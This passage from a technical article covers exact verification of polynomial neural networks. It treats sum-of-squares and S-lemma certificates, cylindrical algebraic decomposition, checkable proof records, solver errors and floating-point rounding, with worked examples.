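For the two-input network and the ball of radius 1/2 around (1, 0), one such identity is

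g = 8(1/4 − (x₁ − 1)² − x₂²) + (x₁ + x₂ − 1)² + (2x₂ + 1)² + 11x₁² + 4(x₁ − 1)².

The first term is at least zero inside the ball. The last two squares add up to at least 44/15, whatever x₁ is, so the margin is at least 2.93 throughout the ball. Anyone can check this proof by multiplying out the right-hand side.

To find an identity like this, a program writes each sum of squares as mᵀQm, where m is a vector of monomials and Q is a symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues. Comparing coefficients on both sides gives linear equations in the entries of the matrices, so the search is a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation problem for which good solvers exist. Khalife, Farhood and Garoche (2026), in *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks*, first fit quadratic inequalities to sample points. They then use such certificates to prove that the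 inequalities hold for an activation function, which the fit alone does not establish.

If g is positive on a closed ball or box, a certificate always exists, but the squares in it may have to be of high degree. Programs therefore start with a low degree and raise it when the search fails. The matrices grow quickly. With 784 inputs, the main matrix has 785 rows for one squaring layer and 308,505 for two. With ten inputs and three squaring layers, it has 1,001 rows, which is large for a semidefinite solver but far smaller than the corresponding CAD.

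The layered encoding can help because each layer interacts directly only with its neighbours. Newton and Papachristodoulou (2022), in *Sparse Polynomial Optimisation for Neural Network Verification*, use this structure to replace one large matrix condition with several small ones. They enclose their networks' ReLU, sigmoid and tanh activations with polynomial inequalities. A squaring network has the same layered structure and needs no enclosure, so the approach should work there too.

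### One squaring layer: easy over a ball, hard over a box

For a network with one squaring layer, the margin is quadratic, and a Euclidean ball also takes just one quadratic inequality, h ≥ 0. In this case certificates of the simplest kind are always sufficient. The reason is the S-lemma, which Vladimir Yakubovich proved in 1971. Suppose g and h are quadratic and h is positive somewhere. Then g is at least zero wherever h is at least zero if and only if there is a number λ ≥ 0 such that

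g(x) − λh(x) ≥ 0 for every x.

If g ≥ λh everywhere for some λ ≥ 0, then g ≥ 0 inside the ball, where h ≥ 0. More surprisingly, the converse also holds, so a certificate of this form exists whenever g ≥ 0 on the ball. Khalife and colleagues use the first direction, known as the S-procedure, to combine many quadratic constraints. The converse generally fails when there are several constraints.

Whether a quadratic is nonnegative everywhere depends only on the eigenvalues of its coefficient matrix, so the program only searches for one number, λ. Applying the lemma to g − δ gives the exact minimum of the margin. The identity above uses λ = 8. The best value, about 14.5, shows that the margin on the ball is at least 4.80. This bound is the true minimum, which g attains near (0.518, −0.132).

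For MNIST, the matrix has 785 rows, and computing its eigenvalues is routine. The degree-2 networks in the Gurobi comparison depend on at most 32 weighted sums of the pixels, so certifying them over a ball would involve at most 32 variables, even for STL10. There is therefore little reason to use CAD for a network with one squaring layer over a Euclidean ball, unless the property involves more than a single margin.

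Certifying a box is much harder, even though the margin is still quadratic, because minimizing a quadratic over a box can solve the maximum-cut problem, which is NP-hard. The problem is to divide the points of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. Give each point i a variable xᵢ between −1 and 1, and add up the products xᵢxⱼ over all edges. This sum is linear in each variable, so it reaches its minimum at a corner of the box, where every variable is −1 or 1. A corner divides the points into two groups, and each edge contributes −1 if it runs between them and 1 if it doesn't. Finding the minimum therefore solves the maximum-cut problem. A squaring network can compute the sum with two hidden units per edge, because each product is a difference of two squares.

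A triangle is enough to show how simple certificates can fail. Its margin is x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₁x₃ + c. Any division of the three points separates at most two of the edges, so the sum of products is never below −1, and the margin is positive on the box whenever c > 1. But a certificate that multiplies each constraint 1 − xᵢ² ≥ 0 by a constant exists only if c is at least 1.5. For values of c between 1 and 1.5, a proof needs products of constraints, as in

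x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₁x₃ + 1 = ½(1 + x₁)(1 + x₂)(1 + x₃) + ½(1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)(1 − x₃).

Both terms on the right are at least zero inside the box.

The hardness result concerns the worst case, but Gurobi solved all the MNIST and CIFAR-10 problems above. Small boxes make the problem easier because the curved part of the margin shrinks with ε², while the linear part shrinks only with ε. When ε is small enough, the margin is almost linear and its minimum is easy to find.

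### Polynomial properties of ReLU networks

Mosaic, the solver of Teuber and colleagues, combines an exact polynomial solver with a trained network. The network is piecewise linear, and the polynomials come from the property. In their cruise-control example, whether a given acceleration is safe depends on the distance to the car in front and on the relative speed, and the formula involves products of these quantities. Mosaic proceeds in four steps:

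1. It encloses the polynomial constraints with piecewise linear ones.
2. It divides the input space so that each part has a single set of linear input constraints.
3. It passes each part to nnenum, a verifier for ReLU networks, which returns all the regions that may contain counterexamples. On each region, the network is a single linear function plus constants.
4. It substitutes that function into the original polynomial constraints and uses Z3 to check whether the region contains a real counterexample.

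The last step makes the method complete and involves only the input variables. For M constraints, N ReLU units and I inputs, the worst-case time is on the order of 2^(M + N + 2^I). If every hidden unit were a variable in a CAD, the worst-case time would be doubly exponential in N as well as in I.

The largest test involved aircraft collision-avoidance networks, each with six hidden layers of 45 units. The networks recommend a climb or descent rate, with a separate network for each previous recommendation. Teuber and colleagues checked them for an intruding aircraft in level flight, over the full range of relative heights, vertical speeds and times to a possible collision. Mosaic produced about 19,000 queries, whereas simply expanding the property's logical structure could have produced up to 39 trillion.

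Two of the eight networks passed, in 0.35 and 0.28 hours. For one of them, the linear enclosure produced false counterexamples, so the proof needed the exact check with Z3. The other six networks failed. Mosaic took 3.7 to 5.5 hours to list all their counterexample regions, which numbered from 5,259 to 49,428 per network. In one counterexample, the network outputs an instruction to descend after an earlier instruction to climb, which leads to a near collision six seconds later.

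This strategy does not transfer to polynomial networks, because they have no linear pieces. But it shows that exact solvers can work with trained networks of a few hundred units when each query has few variables and low degree.

### What CAD would add

The methods differ in what they guarantee and in the answer they return:

| Method | Guarantee | Answer | Largest case described |
|---|---|---|---|
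| Homotopy continuation | finds every typical critical point, apart from numerical errors | distance and nearest boundary point | 8 inputs, cubic activations |
| VPN | proof or counterexample, apart from numerical errors | result for one box | 27,648 inputs, degree 4 |
| S-lemma | exact for one squaring layer and a ball | minimum margin and a short proof | no experiment |
| Sums of squares | sound, complete only if the degree can grow | an algebraic identity | no experiment on polynomial networks |
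| Mosaic | sound and complete for piecewise linear networks | all counterexample regions | 270 ReLU units |
| CAD | exact for all polynomial networks | proof, counterexample or formula | the two-input network |

CAD can settle cases in which the margin comes extremely close to zero, because it computes signs exactly and so distinguishes a tie from a tiny positive margin. The published VPN algorithm, by contrast, stops when its upper and lower bounds are within 10⁻⁶ of each other and then accepts the property if the upper bound is positive. It can therefore accept a network with a tie somewhere in the box.

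CAD also accepts any logical combination of polynomial constraints. The distance method handles only a single margin over a ball, and VPN only a single margin over a box. A rule such as "brake if the distance is less than a given multiple of the squared speed, unless the other car is pulling away" fits neither form, but CAD, NLSAT and covering solvers can all handle it directly.

CAD can also describe a whole safe region instead of testing one that the user has chosen. For the two-input network, one might ask for which values of x₁ the network predicts class 2 for every x₂ between −1/2 and 1/2. The exact answer is

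x₁ < −7/8 or x₁ > 1/4.

Computing the distance from (1, 0) would not reveal the first interval, and a box search would find it only if the user tried a box there. Mosaic's lists of counterexample regions serve a similar purpose. Teuber and colleagues suggest using them to retrain a network or to design a fallback controller.

These advantages matter most for controllers with few inputs. The collision-avoidance tests varied only three quantities, so a polynomial network for the same task, with one or two squaring layers, would be a realistic first test for CAD.

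## Checking a certificate and what it leaves out

A user can check a "satisfiable" answer by running the network on the counterexample, but an "unsatisfiable" answer comes with no counterexample to run. It depends on every root isolation, resultant and comparison in the search. There can be thousands of these steps, and an error in any one of them can invalidate the answer.

Solvers sometimes give wrong answers. In *Verified Quadratic Virtual Substitution for Real Arithmetic*, Scharager, Cordwell and colleagues (2021) compared their own formally verified program with Redlog, Z3, Wolfram Engine and SMT-RAT on 378 benchmark problems and found inconsistencies in some of the tools. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) found that Z3, with its default settings, reports "unsatisfiable" for a formula about finite sets that has a solution. Certification queries contain no finite sets, but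 many users would run them on Z3.

### What a checkable record contains

For ReLU networks, simple programs can already check "unsatisfiable" answers. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, made the verifier Marabou record each proof. Their example is to determine whether the output of the network y = ReLU(−2 · ReLU(x₁ − x₂)) can lie between 0.25 and 0.5 when x₁ is between 2 and 3 and x₂ is between −1 and 1.

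If both ReLUs pass their inputs on unchanged, the outer one receives −2x₁ + 2x₂, which is at most −2 · 2 + 2 · 1 = −2. A ReLU leaves its input unchanged only if the input is non-negative, so this case is impossible. The record lists the multipliers that combine the network's equations to give this contradiction, and it rules out the other cases similarly. A checker only has to multiply, add and compare. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution. On aircraft collision-avoidance networks, writing the records added 5.7% to the running time on average.

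For polynomial constraints, a record of a CAD-based proof would need four parts:

1. the cells, each with its sample point and the constraints that fail there;
2. the bounds of each cell, written as roots of polynomials;
3. the projection polynomials that keep these bounds valid;
4. a demonstration that the cells cover the region.

The covering proof for the two-input network has only four cells:

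| Cell | Constraint that fails |
|---|---|
| x₁ < 1/2 | x₁ ≥ 1/2 |
| x₁ > 1/4 and x₂ < −1/2 | x₂ ≥ −1/2 |
| x₁ > 1/4 and x₂ > 1/2 | x₂ ≤ 1/2 |
| x₁ > 1/4 and x₂ between the roots of g | g ≤ 0 |

Most of this is easy to check. At x₁ = 1, the roots of g are about −1.59 and 2.93, so the last three cells overlap and leave no gap. The hard part is to show that they overlap for every other x₁ > 1/4 as well. Here an identity is enough:

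g = (x₂ + 1/2)(2x₁ − 3x₂ + 7/2) + (4x₁ − 1)(8x₁ + 7)/4.

Anyone can check the identity by multiplying it out. When x₁ > 1/4 and x₂ lies between −1/2 and 1/2, the first product is at least zero and the second is positive, so g is positive. On the box, where x₁ ≥ 1/2, the second product is at least 2.75, so the identity also gives the exact minimum of the margin.

The identity comes from dividing g by x₂ + 1/2, and the remainder is the resultant of these two polynomials. More generally, the resultant of any p and q equals Ap + Bq for some polynomials A and B. If a record includes A and B, a checker can multiply out Ap + Bq to confirm that p and q share no root where the resultant is nonzero. Delineability over a whole cell is harder to check, because it rests on theorems about CAD rather than a single calculation.

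How much a checker can verify from the output also depends on the solver's method. Ábrahám, Davenport and colleagues (2021), in *Proving UNSAT in SMT*, explain that the cells of a full CAD form stacks, so they obviously fill the space, but the output does not show why the constraints keep the same truth value throughout each cell. NLSAT's cells are not arranged in stacks, so it may be hard to check even that they cover the space, whereas the covering method produces an explicit covering. Both NLSAT and coverings still need CAD theory to extend a failure from a point to a cell. However, each failure involves only a few polynomials, and their form may allow a simpler proof, as the identity does here.

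### A proof system for cells and coverings

Nalbach and colleagues divided the theory behind single cells into small rules. Each rule derives one property of a cell, such as "p has constant sign here", from simpler properties. *Extensions of the Cylindrical Algebraic Covering Method for Quantifiers* adds a rule for coverings. It takes a list of intervals for one variable and requires that:

- the first interval has no lower limit and the last has no upper limit;
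- neighbouring intervals leave no gap at the sample point;
- the polynomials that define their bounds are delineable over a connected base cell containing the sample point;
- these bounds stay in the same order over the whole base cell.

The intervals then cover the line above every point of the base cell. In the example, the last condition means that the lower root of g stays below −1/2 and the upper root stays above 1/2.

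These rules could become the steps of a machine-checked proof, but someone would first have to prove the rules themselves in a form a machine can check. Kremer, Ábrahám and colleagues (2021) report that their implementation of coverings in cvc5 makes proofs easier to generate.

A complete record must also cover the less computationally intensive methods that solvers try first. Their steps are less of a problem because, as Kremer points out in the 2022 talk *Formal proofs for Cylindrical Algebraic Coverings*, the facts they use may be hard to find but are easy to prove. For instance, x² ≥ 2x − 1 follows from (x − 1)² ≥ 0.

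### CAD in proof assistants

A proof assistant is a program that uses a small trusted core to check every step of a mathematical proof. Coq, Isabelle and Lean are widely used examples. Formally proving the theorems behind CAD in one of them would let a checker apply those theorems to a solver's record.

Assia Mahboubi had implemented CAD in Coq by 2007. Ábrahám, Davenport and colleagues report in their 2021 paper that the project never proved this implementation correct. It did prove other methods correct, but these are far too slow to check the results of current solvers.

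*A Verified Decision Procedure for Univariate Real Arithmetic with the BKR Algorithm* (2021) handles problems with one variable in Isabelle. It states that nobody had yet fully verified CAD for several variables in any theorem prover. *A First Complete Algorithm for Real Quantifier Elimination in Isabelle/HOL* (2022) handles several variables, but with an algorithm other than CAD. The verified program of Scharager and colleagues works on polynomials of low degree, so it may suit networks with one squaring layer.

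Work in Lean during 2026 covers methods close to CAD:

- *Formalizing Wu-Ritt Method in Lean 4* (2026) proves the correctness of a method that breaks systems of polynomial equations into simpler ones. It does not yet provide a program to run.
- *Automated Tactics for Polynomial Reasoning in Lean 4* (2026) lets an outside algebra system do the computing and has Lean check the results. It can confirm that one polynomial is a combination of others, which is the form of the resultant identity Ap + Bq.
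- Mascarenhas, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization of a Proof Calculus for Incremental Linearization*, formalise the rules of one of the cheaper methods that solvers combine with CAD.

None of these projects verifies CAD itself.

Philipp's project has come furthest in checking the answers of a widely used solver. It extended Z3 to write certificates and built two verified checkers for them. Together with a separate checker for bit-level arithmetic, they confirmed the answers to all 3,726 queries from a set of program-verification tasks. The certificate format covers linear arithmetic and a sign rule for products, but it has no rule for CAD cells. When Z3 cannot justify a step, it marks the step as a hole, and the checkers reject any proof that depends on one. AI agents wrote all the code and proofs, including about 45,000 lines of Isabelle, so labour may no longer be the main obstacle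 to formalising CAD.

For many margins, a sum-of-squares certificate is easier to check. *From LLM-Generated Conjectures to Lean Formalizations* (2026) describes a Lean tool that verifies such certificates by expanding both sides to confirm that they are equal, then confirming that the squares cannot be negative. *Exact rational certificates and a Lean formalization of the eleven-variable Vasc inequality* (2026) combines exact certificates with a Lean proof for an inequality in eleven variables, more variables than a full CAD can usually handle. Users who need CAD itself can run two solvers with independent code and treat agreement between them as good evidence, though not as a proof.

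### Misread verdicts

A correct solver can still mislead a user who asks the wrong question or misreads the answer.

A solver that ignores nullification can wrongly return "unsatisfiable", and users can't distinguish that answer from a correct one. They should therefore check that their solver detects or avoids nullification. A good record would list, for each polynomial, a coefficient that is nonzero at the sample point, which shows that the polynomial isn't nullified there.

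An "unknown" result or a timeout does not show whether the network is safe. A script that looks for the word "satisfiable" and otherwise prints "certified" will wrongly certify the network in both cases. A digit classifier with nine separate queries is certified only if all nine return "unsatisfiable".

**A cell that stops short of the region.** For example, the cell around (1, 0) with simplified bounds leaves a strip along the left side of the box unchecked. Comparing the cell's bounds with every side of the region shows the gap. Missing even a single corner matters. At ε = (13 − √71)/7, the only tie is at the lower left corner, so a method that checks only open cells would find no counterexample, and neither would a query for g < 0 instead of g ≤ 0.

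Suppose x runs from 0 to 1 and class 1 has the margins g₂ = x − 0.25 and g₃ = 0.75 − x. The prediction changes near both ends of the interval, and the correct query, "g₂ ≤ 0 or g₃ ≤ 0", has solutions such as x = 0. If the user negates the property wrongly and writes "and" instead of "or", the query has no solution, because no x makes both margins zero or negative. The solver correctly answers "unsatisfiable", but the network is not safe.

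Two test runs catch many encoding errors. The first checks the region's constraints alone, which should be satisfiable, because an accidentally empty region makes every property appear true. The second checks a region with a known counterexample, such as the box with ε = 0.7, and should also return "satisfiable".

Even a valid proof may be about the wrong problem. Solver scripts use the commands "push" and "pop" to add constraints temporarily, for example to test one class at a time. Philipp found that the new solver Sundance ignores these commands and combines all the constraints in the script. With a script for nine classes, this defect would join the nine negated margins with "and", which is the error described above. A checker therefore has to read the original query itself rather than accept the solver's version.

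### Rounding in the deployed program

When two scores are nearly equal, rounding in the deployed network can change the prediction.

Suppose the two-input network runs on a machine that keeps three significant digits. At the input (0.376, −0.698), the weighted sums are u = −1.02 and v = 1.43. The exact scores are 6.1257 for class 1 and 6.1302 for class 2, so the exact network predicts class 2. The machine rounds u² from 1.0404 to 1.04 and v² from 2.0449 to 2.04. Both scores then come out as 6.12, and the tie goes to class 1.

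The same thing happens on a smaller scale with standard 32-bit numbers, which have about seven significant digits. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give an example with the activation x/(1 + |x|), which never decreases in exact arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic, its value falls from 0.9375 to about 0.93749994 as x rises from 15 to about 15.000003. The order of additions can also change the result, so the same network may give different scores on different hardware.

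Rounding can also affect the verifier. Tsao and Talbot report in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* that several leading verifiers can wrongly declare a network safe because they neglect their own rounding errors. Exact CAD avoids this problem, but its proof still covers the network as computed in exact arithmetic, not the program that runs.

Another option is to verify the program's code directly, but current tools are not ready for this. Manino and colleagues tested eight software verifiers on 912 small programs containing neural network code. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict for 11% of the programs and an incorrect one for 3%.

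A more practical approach is to prove a larger margin. If rounding changes each score by at most η anywhere in the region, the difference between two scores changes by at most 2η. So if the exact margin is at least δ everywhere in the region and δ > 2η, the program makes the same prediction as the exact network. To prove g ≥ δ, the user replaces g ≤ 0 in the query with g < δ.

We can work out the error bound by hand for the two-input network on the box with ε = 0.5. Let ρ be the largest relative error of one operation, which is 2⁻²⁴ for 32-bit numbers. Each operation adds an error of at most ρ times the size of its result, and squaring a number t roughly multiplies its existing error by 2|t|. Doubling a number is exact. The table leaves out products of two rounding errors, which are negligible here.

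| Value | Largest size on the box | Error at most |
|---|---|---|
| u | 2.5 | 2.5ρ |
| v | 6 | 15.5ρ |
| u² | 6.25 | 18.75ρ |
| v² | 36 | 222ρ |
| Score of class 1 | 50.5 | 358.5ρ |
| Score of class 2 | 79.25 | 620.25ρ |

The errors of the two scores add up to less than 979ρ, or about 0.00006. The exact margin is at least 2.75, so the proof covers the 32-bit program as well. It would not cover a program that rounds every result to the 16-bit format BFloat16, though that program might still predict class 2 everywhere. In BFloat16, ρ is 2⁻⁸, so the error bound rises to about 3.8, which is more than 2.75.

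For larger networks, a program can compute the error bound with interval arithmetic that rounds lower limits down and upper limits up, as Tsao and Talbot's verifier does. The bound must also allow for any order of operations the hardware might use. According to Manino and colleagues, standard files for exchanging networks do not contain enough detail to determine that order.

### Polynomials that stand in for other activations

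Sometimes the deployed network uses ReLU, and the user replaces the ReLU with a polynomial only to make verification possible. A proof about the polynomial network then cannot be carried over to the original without a bound on the difference between them. Networks that run on encrypted data avoid this problem because the deployed network is already polynomial.

For inputs between −1 and 1, the polynomial

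q(t) = t²/2 + t/2 + 1/16

differs from ReLU(t) by at most 1/16. Outside this interval the difference grows quickly, so the user must also prove that every value entering q stays between −1 and 1 throughout the region.

To see how the error passes through a layer, compare one unit in the two networks. Suppose the k-th value entering the unit differs between the networks by at most Eₖ, and the unit gives this value the weight wₖ. Let z be the weighted sum in the ReLU network and ẑ the sum in the polynomial network. They differ by at most Σ|wₖ|Eₖ. Applying ReLU to two numbers never increases the distance between them, so

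|ReLU(z) − q(ẑ)| ≤ |ReLU(z) − ReLU(ẑ)| + |ReLU(ẑ) − q(ẑ)| ≤ Σ|wₖ|Eₖ + 1/16.

In the first hidden layer, both networks receive the same inputs, so their corresponding outputs differ by at most 1/16. A unit in the second layer with weights 0.6 and −0.4 adds another 1/16, for a total of 1/8. If the margin is twice the output of one such unit minus the output of another, its error is at most 3/8. The ReLU network is therefore safe if the polynomial margin is always greater than 3/8. If that margin falls below 3/8 somewhere but stays above −3/8, the comparison does not show whether the ReLU network is safe.

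These bounds can grow quickly with depth. If the absolute values of the weights entering each unit add up to 10, the error after three hidden layers can reach 111/16, or about 6.9. A higher-degree polynomial fits better, but ReLU has a corner at zero, so doubling the degree only about halves the best possible error. Raising the degree also makes CAD much slower. For a ReLU network, encoding the two linear pieces exactly is usually better.

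### What the property leaves out

A certificate covers only the region in the query. The certificate for the box with ε = 0.5 around (1, 0) does not cover the input (0, 1), where the same network predicts class 1. In high dimensions, even a wide box is a tiny part of the input space. If each of 784 pixels can change by up to 0.05 in either direction on a scale from 0 to 1, the box contains at most a fraction 10⁻⁷⁸⁴ of all possible images.

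Results for a whole test set have the same limit. The MNIST certificates of Abad Rocamora and colleagues cover only the boxes around the images they tested. For a new handwritten digit, these results give only a statistical expectation unless someone runs the verifier on that digit.

The region may also leave out the changes that matter in practice. Tsao and Talbot mention a stop sign that a network misreads because of a sticker. A sticker changes a few pixels a lot, so the altered image falls outside a box that lets each pixel change only slightly. Rotating an image by a few degrees can also change many pixels too much for a small box. Such cases need their own regions, such as one with the angle of rotation as a variable.

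Finally, a prediction can be constant across a region and still be wrong. Manino and colleagues define robustness by comparing each prediction with the network's own prediction at the centre of the region. If that prediction is wrong, a certificate shows that the network makes the same mistake throughout the region. Tsao and Talbot instead compare the scores with the correct label, so their certificate also requires the test input to be classified correctly. But in a large region the correct label may change, for instance where a 1 gradually becomes a 7, and a certificate would then prove that the network misclassifies part of the region.
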